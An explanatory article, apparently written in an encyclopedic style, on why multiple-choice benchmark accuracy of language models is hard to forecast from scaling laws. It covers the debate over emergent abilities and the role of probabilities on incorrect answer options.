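# Incorrect answer options and the difficulty of forecasting language model benchmark performance from scaling laws

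## How multiple-choice questions are scored and what scaling laws predict

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Developers *pre-train* the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting a very large body of text. Researchers can forecast with some success how well a bigger model will do at this by using *scaling laws*, which are formulas fitted to smaller models. The bigger model's score on a particular test, its *downstream performance*, has been much harder to forecast. Many of these tests are multiple-choice, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong answers. A model's score depends on the probabilities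 it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, and ordinary scaling laws do not predict the probabilities of the wrong answers. Other researchers attribute the difficulty to the choice of metric, or think that accuracy is easier to forecast than this paper suggests.

Developers want such forecasts before they pay for an expensive training run, and safety teams want to know roughly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Governments want the forecasts for regulation and economic planning, where pre-training loss is of little direct use.

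### Tokens, log-likelihood and pre-training loss

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The *log-likelihood* of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to it when it was the token that came next. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer string is a product of many small numbers, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A log-likelihood of zero means the model gave the actual next token a probability of one, and lower probabilities give more negative values.

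*Pre-training loss* is the average of these log-likelihoods over a large sample of ordinary text, with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + … + log P(token T | all earlier tokens)]

A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e^−2, about 0.14, for the token that came next. The loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so one cannot directly compare the losses of two models that split it differently. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to average over bytes instead of tokens.

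### The scaling law for loss

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. The estimate leaves out part of the cost of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. Schaeffer and colleagues count that part as negligible so long as the model is wide in comparison with the length of text it handles.

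The same compute can go into a large model and little text or into a small model and a lot of it, and the resulting loss differs. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They proposed that the final loss follows

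L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with five constants to estimate from the results. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since text is partly unpredictable; it should equal the entropy of natural text, and no amount of scaling removes it. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, which even a perfectly trained model of that size would pay. B/D^b is the penalty for stopping after D tokens, that is, after a finite number of steps on a sample of all the text there could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, call this arguably the most popular form for such laws.

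The constants in the original paper were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. The original team's optimiser had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the constants enough to spoil the fit. The corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

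With these exponents, each doubling of parameters or tokens removes a little over a fifth of the corresponding penalty. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the formula, its two penalties are about 0.08 each and its predicted loss is 1.97. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.53. Chinchilla took about 4,900 times as much compute as the smaller model would, which raises the typical probability of the next token from about 0.08 to about 0.14.

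### From log-likelihoods to a score

Multiple-choice questions suit language models partly because a fixed list of options avoids the difficulty of scoring free-form answers. A correct answer can be phrased in many ways, and Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

One example is the question "Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?", with the options carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. An evaluation program scores it as follows.

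1. It appends the first option to the question, runs the model over the whole string, and reads off the log-likelihood of each token in the option, given everything before that token. The sum is the option's log-likelihood. It then does the same for the other options.
2. It exponentiates each sum, which turns it back into a probability. This is the option's *vocabulary probability*, its probability among all the texts the model could produce at that point. If the model gives 0.025 to "carbon" and then 0.8 to "dioxide", the vocabulary probability of "carbon dioxide" is 0.02.
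3. It drops every text that is not on the list and divides each option's vocabulary probability by the total for the list. The result is the *choice probability*.
4. It takes the option with the largest choice probability as the model's answer.

Written out, with p for vocabulary probability and q for choice probability, the third step for option i among k options is

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k)

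Suppose a model gives the four gases the vocabulary probabilities in the second column below. The last column matters only for the later discussion of option length.

| Option | Vocabulary probability | Log-likelihood | Choice probability | Log-likelihood per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide (correct) | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.3125 | −0.28 |
| oxygen | 0.03 | −3.51 | 0.469 | −0.58 |
| nitrogen | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.156 | −0.58 |
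| hydrogen | 0.004 | −5.52 | 0.0625 | −0.69 |

The vocabulary probabilities of the four options add up to 0.064. The other 0.936 is spread over texts that aren't among the options, such as "CO2", and the model gets no credit for these even when they are correct. The correct option has a vocabulary probability of 0.02, so its choice probability is 0.02 / 0.064 = 0.3125. Oxygen has a higher choice probability, so the program marks the model's answer wrong.

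*Accuracy* on a single question is 1 if the correct option has the largest choice probability and 0 otherwise. Over a benchmark it is the average of these ones and zeros, the share of questions the model gets right. Random guessing among four options yields 25%, the *chance level*. Exponentiating and renormalising do not change the order of the options, so the whole verdict hangs on one comparison, for which the *margin* is a convenient measure:

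margin = log p(correct option) − log p(most probable incorrect option)

The answer counts as right when the margin is above zero. Here the margin is log 0.02 − log 0.03, or −0.41, so the answer counts as wrong. The margin does not measure how far the model is from certainty, and this calculation does not use the probabilities of nitrogen or hydrogen.

The *Brier score* uses every option. It is the sum of squared differences between the choice probabilities and the ideal answer, where y is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest:

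Brier score = (y_1 − q_1)² + (y_2 − q_2)² + … + (y_k − q_k)²

The Brier score is 0 for a perfect answer and 2 for full confidence in an incorrect option. For the photosynthesis question, the terms are 0.473, 0.220, 0.024 and 0.004, which add up to about 0.72. Uniform guessing would score 0.75, so the model does slightly better than guessing by this measure, even though its accuracy on the question is zero.

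The loss law does not predict any of the four probabilities in the table. L is an average over a very large amount of ordinary text, but the score on this question depends on the probabilities of four particular strings, three of which are wrong answers. A model with lower loss would probably give "carbon dioxide" a probability above 0.02. It may well give "oxygen" a higher probability too, since oxygen is a gas often mentioned in writing about photosynthesis, and the law does not determine which of the two probabilities grows faster. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the steps from log-likelihood to accuracy weaken the statistical relationship between score and compute for this sort of reason.

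### Two answer formats, and the length of the options

In the procedure above, the prompt does not list the answer options. Evaluators call this the *cloze* format, after the fill-in-the-gap exercise. In the other common format, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters. The same definitions apply, with letters in place of answer texts. If a model has learned this format and puts nearly all its probability on the four letters, vocabulary probability and choice probability are almost equal, whereas in the cloze example they were 0.02 and 0.3125.

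The question format can determine whether a model scores above chance. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested 15 base models, which are pre-trained but not tuned to follow instructions, in both formats on ten benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with answer letters and above chance with answer texts (the cloze format). Strong models did much better with letters. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with texts. One built-in limit of the cloze format is that it cannot properly handle options such as "none of the above".

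Gu and colleagues also tracked one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then climbed past the cloze score, which levelled off. The cloze score was already informative while the letter score was flat, so the model had some of the knowledge but could not yet answer by letter. A forecaster with only the early letter scores would have had no trend to extrapolate. People have this problem in mind when they speak of *emergent abilities*, which appear in larger models with no sign of them in the smaller models' scores.

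Cloze scoring with raw log-likelihoods also favours short answers, because every additional token lowers an option's log-likelihood. Evaluation programs often correct for this by dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, characters or bytes in the option. In the photosynthesis example, the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", is the longest option. Dividing by characters gives it the highest score, −0.28 against −0.58 for oxygen, so the model now gets the question right even though its probabilities haven't changed.

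*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that cloze scoring confuses how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as a piece of language. Another correction separates the two by subtracting the log-likelihood that the option has after the bare word "Answer:", with no question before it. The difference measures how much the question raised the option's probability. Gu and colleagues recommend this correction for benchmarks with unusual wording in the options, such as ARC-Challenge, and dividing the log-likelihood by the option's length in characters for several others, including MMLU. On their models, these recommendations came close to the best available choice for each task.

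Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in a footnote to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that the exponentiated figures are no longer the model's own probabilities after either correction. The term "vocabulary probability" therefore strictly applies only to uncorrected scores. The paper also shows how much the settings matter. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, using two defensible set-ups with different formats, length corrections, metrics and ways of averaging over tasks. The two rankings were largely opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (−1 would be exact reversal). A curve of score against compute therefore always applies to one particular set-up.

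All of this requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. Evaluators then have to score an answer that the model writes out, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) did for the closed models in its comparison.

### Fitting a curve and forecasting a new model

Fitting a formula means choosing constants that bring it close to existing results. In a *held-out forecast*, the researcher fits the formula to smaller models only, uses it to predict the result of a larger model, and then compares the prediction with that model's actual result. A formula with five adjustable constants can fit existing results closely and still forecast poorly.

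A scaling law for loss can fit existing runs well but predict larger ones less accurately. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the data behind the original law, and the fit was good even for the largest training budgets. When they fitted it only to the low-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute, the predictions were visibly worse, and they worsened further as the gap in compute grew. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for how many examples the model processes per update, extrapolated better in their tests at up to 1,000 times the compute, though the models in those tests had no more than 2 billion parameters.

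Quite different constants can fit the same data about equally well. For four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for every version of the scaling law that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. They differed much less in the loss itself, because the curve is nearly flat at that end. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, doubling Chinchilla's compute (with parameters and tokens growing in step) lowers the loss by only about 0.02, so a small disagreement about loss becomes a large one about compute. On this evidence, the common claim that pre-training loss is predictable seems fair if it refers to the loss value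 itself, over a moderate gap in scale.

The same test applies to benchmark forecasts, with accuracy in place of loss. It is easy to fit a smooth curve to the scores of existing models, but if the fit includes the largest of those models, it does little to show that their scores could have been predicted.

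## The view that the scoring metric creates sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and most researchers use this definition. As training compute increases, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

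One of their examples is arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then scores rose sharply with the 13-billion-parameter model, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, had already misled forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance in the one-example version, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the changes they had proposed, using about eight times as much compute.

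These charts have few points at the largest scales. Gopher and Chinchilla, two of the model families in the MMLU comparison, have no models between their 7-billion-parameter model and their largest one, which used about 43 times as much compute for Gopher and 66 times as much for Chinchilla. The data therefore cannot show whether the score jumped at one point or rose steadily across the gap.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. On their account, the probability of getting each token right improves smoothly with scale, and the metric turns that improvement into a jump. Rylan Schaeffer is also the first author of the 2024 paper about incorrect options, but the 2023 argument does not depend on those options.

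### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Suppose that the loss per token on a task's correct answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of the correct token is then p = exp(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards one as N grows. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the evaluator gives a point only if all of them are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

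P(exact match) ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

The evaluator could instead count the wrong tokens. Their expected number is L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For a ten-token answer, the two metrics compare as follows:

| p | Loss per token | Probability of an exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
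| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three mistakes per answer, but the exact-match score only rises from 0.1% to 11%. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more, and the score rises to 90%. The exact-match score is a continuous, non-linear function of p that stays close to zero until p is high and then rises steeply. Longer answers make the rise steeper.

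This cannot explain a jump on a multiple-choice test scored by answer letter, because each answer is a single token. Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit as a cause, and called it an incomplete explanation at best because classification tasks show jumps too. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice accuracy is a step function. The model gets no credit for a question while the margin is below zero and full credit as soon as it is above zero, however small the change in the probabilities.

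Even if the score on each question changes in a single step, the benchmark score can still rise gradually. Suppose a larger model improves the margin on every question by 0.5. If the margins were spread evenly between −2 and 2, accuracy would rise from 50% to 62.5%. If 60% of the questions had margins between −0.5 and 0, accuracy would rise by 60 percentage points. Explaining a jump in a whole benchmark therefore also requires assuming that the margins on many questions cross zero at about the same scale.

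A small test can also hide a low success rate. The lowest score above zero on a test of n questions is 1/n. In the first row of the table, the true success rate is about one in a thousand, so the model would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, but would get about ten answers right on a 10,000-question test. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed has only 32 questions. Adding questions solves this problem, but the exact-match curve stays just as steep.

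### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact-match scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with scale. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer, and the improvement with scale looked smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

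Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt this view in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They point out that the chart of results with more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a large rise look gentle. On the longer answers, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues call the match between their formula and the data "qualitative" and give no error bounds or statistical test. The objection is fair about the size of the rise, but the small models still scored above chance, so a forecaster with enough test questions would have had a trend to work with. The data also cannot show how sudden the rise was, because the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

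Most of the other model families with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for them. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a real change in the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. To detect jumps, they used a score that divides the range of a model family's results by the typical change from one model size to the next. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible jumps. They then checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand and found that over 92% appeared under either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match.

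If most tasks used these two metrics, most jumps would appear under them anyway, so the 92% needs some context. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and that the other metrics show no jump. Berti and colleagues object that the cut-off for counting as a jump, a score of 100, is too strict. Four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would score only 8.5. This is also below the looser cut-off of 20 that they suggest, so the measure itself may work poorly when there are only a few models.

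Some apparent jumps may also be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper gives the total as about a million), and a few of these would probably look like jumps even if nothing unusual had happened.

Because outputs were available for LaMDA, a Google model family, the researchers could replace multiple-choice accuracy with the Brier score on tasks that had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared, but Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks. Later experiments on other models found jumps that persist under the Brier score, and the 2024 paper found that switching to it does not make multiple-choice results much more predictable.

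In the last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities in them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, and under this metric the ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar result when the researchers gave credit only for correctly classifying several characters in a row. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that the jumps in language models had the same cause.

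The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and they claim only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. They also accept that some jumps could come from a real break in the power law. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

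### How later work judges the dispute

In 2025 and 2026, most authors who reviewed the question accepted that metrics cause some jumps but doubted that they cause all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes this position, citing sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Some of this evidence comes from following a single model through training. It shows that learning can be sudden, but not that performance jumps between a smaller and a larger finished model.

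Berti and colleagues go further and reject the idea that the jumps disappear. They rely partly on Wei and colleagues, who still saw jumps after rescoring three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE. These two metrics compare an answer with a reference text by the word sequences they share. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because partial credit does not make a metric linear. BLEU takes a geometric mean over matching sequences of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero even if most of its words are right. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues found that both metrics fall sharply when the error rate per token rises from 0.05 to 0.1.

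Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, call the metric critique foundational for their work. They trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and report that early in training its output changed abruptly from random fragments to proper words. The change appeared in the statistics of the model's vocabulary but not in its loss. A jump in the number of correct words but not in the loss is roughly what one would expect from p^L, since one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. This problem is less obvious in their other measures, such as average word length.

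Evidence for gradual improvement comes from much larger samples of models. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of public leaderboard results, covering 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. The statistical model allowed for differences in architecture, but the leaderboard also mixes models with very different training data. If each model family improved suddenly at a different size, the average could still look gradual.

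Some authors think benchmark curves are the wrong evidence for emergence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), whose framework Berti and colleagues adopt, hold that an ability is emergent only if a simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour has formed inside the network. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that the debate about metrics misses what emergence is. They may be right about what "emergence" means, but a forecaster needs to predict the next model's score whether or not the ability is emergent in their sense.

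### Whether a smoother metric gives a forecast

Both sides agree that models can improve while their scores stay flat. In their own appendix, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's score jumped. The loss was already falling in the small models that scored close to chance, but they concluded that this did not explain the jumps or help predict the scale at which they would occur. On the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the same scale as the score, which a constant power law would not produce.

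Schaeffer and colleagues showed that token edit distance improves smoothly across four GPT-3 models, but they did not make a held-out forecast, such as fitting the three smaller models and predicting the fourth. Their formula suggests one could do so by extrapolating the loss on the answer tokens and converting it to an exact-match score with exp(−L × loss).

However, converting a forecast of the loss into a score magnifies errors. If an answer has ten tokens and the true loss is 0.105 per token, the exact-match score is 35%. A forecast that is off by 0.05 per token would give a predicted score of 21% or 58%, depending on the direction of the error. For an answer of 100 tokens, the same error would change the predicted score by a factor of about 150. So even if the metric is the whole cause of a jump, the jump may still be hard to predict.

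The formula also treats every token as equally hard. Multiplying the tokens' own probabilities is sound for one question, but the formula uses a single p for every token and every question. If p is 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.61 on the other half, the average is 0.8. With ten-token answers, the formula then predicts a score of 11%, but the real score would be about 46%, nearly all of it from the easy half. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false and that error rates vary between tokens, and they offer p^L only as an approximation. It described the general pattern well enough on their two arithmetic tasks, but there is less reason to trust it on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

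One could avoid the conversion by forecasting the smooth metric and ignoring exact match, but people often need exact success. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 when asked for 4237 + 5487. The edit distance is only one, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want from the model. They advise using linear or continuous metrics for forecasting, and collecting a lot of test data when only exact success is acceptable. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how to convert a forecast of the smooth metric into a forecast of the metric people care about. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei still listed the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons why emergence is notable.

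Multiple-choice tests raise a further difficulty because p^L includes only the probability of the correct answer. For three of the LaMDA tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options. The two moved together in the smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy began to rise. A forecast of the correct option's probability alone could not have identified that scale.

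## The argument that incorrect options make accuracy hard to predict

On the three LaMDA tasks, accuracy started to rise only where the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options separated. In a 2024 paper, presented at ICML in 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues offer a general explanation along these lines. They argue that the probability of the correct option alone follows compute closely, and that this relationship weakens once the score also depends on the incorrect options.

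### Measuring how closely a score follows compute

To find the step that weakens the relationship between score and compute, the researchers needed many models that differed mainly in training compute. They used five families of open models, each released in many sizes or with many *checkpoints*, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Pythia supplied two series, for a total of six.

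| Series | What grows | Models or checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Parameters, from 14 million to 12 billion, with 300 billion training tokens each | 9 |
| Pythia 12B | Training tokens, from 2 million to 300 billion | 8 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Parameters, from 111 million to 13 billion, and tokens with them (about 20 per parameter) | 7 |
| OLMo 7B | Training tokens, from 4 billion to 2.4 trillion | 7 |
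| INCITE 7B | Training tokens, from 240 billion to 1 trillion | 6 |
| Amber 7B (from the LLM360 project) | Training tokens, from zero to 1.26 trillion | 13 |

None of these was a frontier model even in 2024. The largest training run in the table, OLMo 7B on 2.4 trillion tokens, took about 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND estimate.

The questions came from twelve benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MathQA, SciQ and MMLU. The researchers analysed each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. They scored everything with the default settings of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI.

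Schaeffer and colleagues studied single questions instead of a benchmark's average score. For one ARC question and the nine Pythia sizes, for example, there are nine pairs of compute and score, and the correlation between the two measures how regularly the score rises with compute. They calculated this correlation for every question, which gave them a distribution of correlations for each benchmark. They did this for each metric in the chain: the log-likelihood of the correct option, its vocabulary probability, its choice probability, the Brier score and accuracy.

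They used three kinds of correlation. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks instead of values, so it equals 1 whenever the score rises at every step, however unevenly. Kendall's measures how often, across pairs of models, the one with more compute also has the higher score.

### Where the correlation drops

On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct option had a Spearman correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions, whichever series of models one took. For the choice probability, only about 40% of the questions passed that mark. The Brier score did about as badly as the choice probability, and accuracy did worse than both. Six checkpoints in random order would pass 0.75 only about 5% of the time, so even 40% is far from chance. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns, which Schaeffer and colleagues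 summarise as an ordering, from the metric that follows compute most closely to the one that follows it least:

log-likelihood ≥ vocabulary probability > choice probability ≥ Brier score > accuracy

To check the ordering more widely, they summarized each distribution with four numbers: the mean, the median, the area under the curve that shows the share of questions above each correlation value, and the distance from an ideal case in which all correlations are 1 (or all are −1). Across all combinations of benchmark, model series and summary number, the ordering held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's.

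However, three of the four summary numbers carry much the same information. The area under that curve always equals the mean plus one. The distance, if it is the usual first-order Wasserstein distance, equals one minus the mean whenever the mean is positive. Counting them separately makes the agreement look broader than it is. It is more impressive that the ordering recurs across so many benchmarks and in models from five developers.

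The step in the chain that converts a log-likelihood into a probability is not evidence about predictability. It loses no information, since taking the logarithm reverses it. It leaves both rank correlations unchanged and affects Pearson's correlation only by changing the shape of the trend.

Part of the drop at accuracy comes from the method and would appear even if every incorrect option behaved in a perfectly regular way. On a single question, accuracy is either 0 or 1. If the first seven of eight checkpoints get a question wrong and the last gets it right, the Spearman correlation is only 0.58, because seven of the scores are tied. If the answer had turned right halfway through the series, the correlation would be 0.87. For a question that every checkpoint gets right, the correlation is undefined.

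The step from vocabulary probability to choice probability does not have this problem. Both scores are continuous, and choice probability adds only the probabilities of the incorrect options, so any change in the order of the scores must come from them. The fall from 90% to 40% is therefore the best evidence in the paper. However, the 60% of questions that miss the threshold include any on which the choice probability of the correct option falls steadily, giving a correlation near −1. A forecaster could extrapolate that trend.

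The 90% is also partly due to the early checkpoints. Amber's series begins with an untrained model, and the Pythia 12B series begins after only 2 million tokens. Almost any English phrase, correct answer or not, becomes far more probable between such a checkpoint and a fully trained model. This raises the choice probability little, because the incorrect options become more probable too. Correlations over the later checkpoints alone would be more useful to a forecaster who already has a decent model and wants to predict the performance of the next one. INCITE's series has only later checkpoints, but they span just a factor of four in compute. INCITE was a slight outlier. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark questions had leaked into its training text, though the narrow compute range could also be the reason.

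### How one incorrect option can decide the result

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a four-option question on which the correct option has a vocabulary probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, at 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has nearly all of it, even though the correct option's probability is the same.

The same thing can happen as models grow. Suppose that two larger models answer the photosynthesis question, and that the vocabulary probability of "carbon dioxide" doubles each time, while nitrogen and hydrogen stay at 0.01 and 0.004. These are invented numbers, like those in the original example. The result now depends on oxygen:

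| Model | Carbon dioxide (correct) | Oxygen | Choice probability of carbon dioxide | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 | wrong |
| Second, if oxygen rises slowly | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.45 | 0.47 | right |
| Third, if oxygen rises slowly | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.26 | right |
| Second, if oxygen rises quickly | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.79 | wrong |
| Third, if oxygen rises quickly | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.83 | wrong |

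A forecaster who tracked only the correct option would see the same two doublings in both cases. If oxygen rises quickly, the answer stays wrong and the choice probability barely moves. The Brier score gets worse, because the model grows more confident in one mistake. The choice probability still rises at each step in both cases, so its Spearman correlation with model size is 1 in both, which shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee the model will ever answer correctly.

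On several benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options rise and fall together, and that both typically increase with compute. This fits the photosynthesis question, where a better model may well assign a higher probability to oxygen too. The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), listing the options in the prompt substantially increases their total probability but does not always improve accuracy.

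At any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted vocabulary probability against choice probability for benchmarks such as MathQA, and found that almost any value of one could occur with almost any value of the other.

These comparisons appear to pool all the questions in a benchmark, which weakens them as evidence. Questions differ in subject, wording and the length of their options, and a ten-word option has a tiny vocabulary probability in any model. Much of the spread could come from differences between questions that persist across models, which would not make prediction harder for a forecaster who fitted each question separately. The correlations are better evidence because they were calculated within each question.

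*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), a later study of a different subject, found a change at the same step. It examines how much language models gain from looking up documents before they answer, and how this gain depends on model size and the amount of training. The researchers fitted the same formula to three targets on six multiple-choice benchmarks: the likelihood of the correct answer, the Brier score over the options, and the rate of wrong decisions. Small, lightly trained models generally gained most when the target was likelihood. This pattern reversed on five of the six benchmarks when the target was wrong decisions, with large, heavily trained models gaining most. The change already appeared with the Brier score, which takes the incorrect options into account but doesn't require picking a top option. This supports the claim that the comparison with incorrect options, and not just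 all-or-nothing scoring, can alter a scaling trend.

How well the correct answer's likelihood predicts accuracy also varies by task. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) adjusted its tasks and prompts so that the loss on the correct answer would generally predict accuracy. An S-shaped curve relating the two then explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy, a lenient threshold, for 16 of 17 regions in a survey of people's values but only 15 of 24 psychology experiments.

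### When a wrong answer turns right

One can work out when a growing model would get a question right if both log-probabilities followed straight lines. Let x be the number of factors of ten by which compute grows beyond the present model. For the correct option and its strongest rival, suppose that

log p(correct) = a_c + b_c × x

log p(incorrect) = a_i + b_i × x

The margin is the first line minus the second:

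margin(x) = (a_c − a_i) + (b_c − b_i) × x

It reaches zero at

x* = (a_i − a_c) / (b_c − b_i)

which is the initial gap divided by the difference in slope. If the incorrect option rises as fast as the correct one, or faster, the model never closes the gap.

In the photosynthesis example, the initial gap is log 0.03 − log 0.02, or 0.405. If each step in the table above stood for ten times more compute, carbon dioxide would have a slope of 0.69. If oxygen rises slowly, its average slope is 0.14, so the answer would become correct after about 0.7 factors of ten, or between five and six times the initial compute. If oxygen rises quickly, its average slope is 0.80, so the answer would never become correct.

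Closer races are much harder to call. The following numbers are again an illustration and not measurements:

| Difference in slope per tenfold compute | Factors of ten until the answer turns right | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.03 | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | about 11,000 times |
| 0 or less | never | none is enough |

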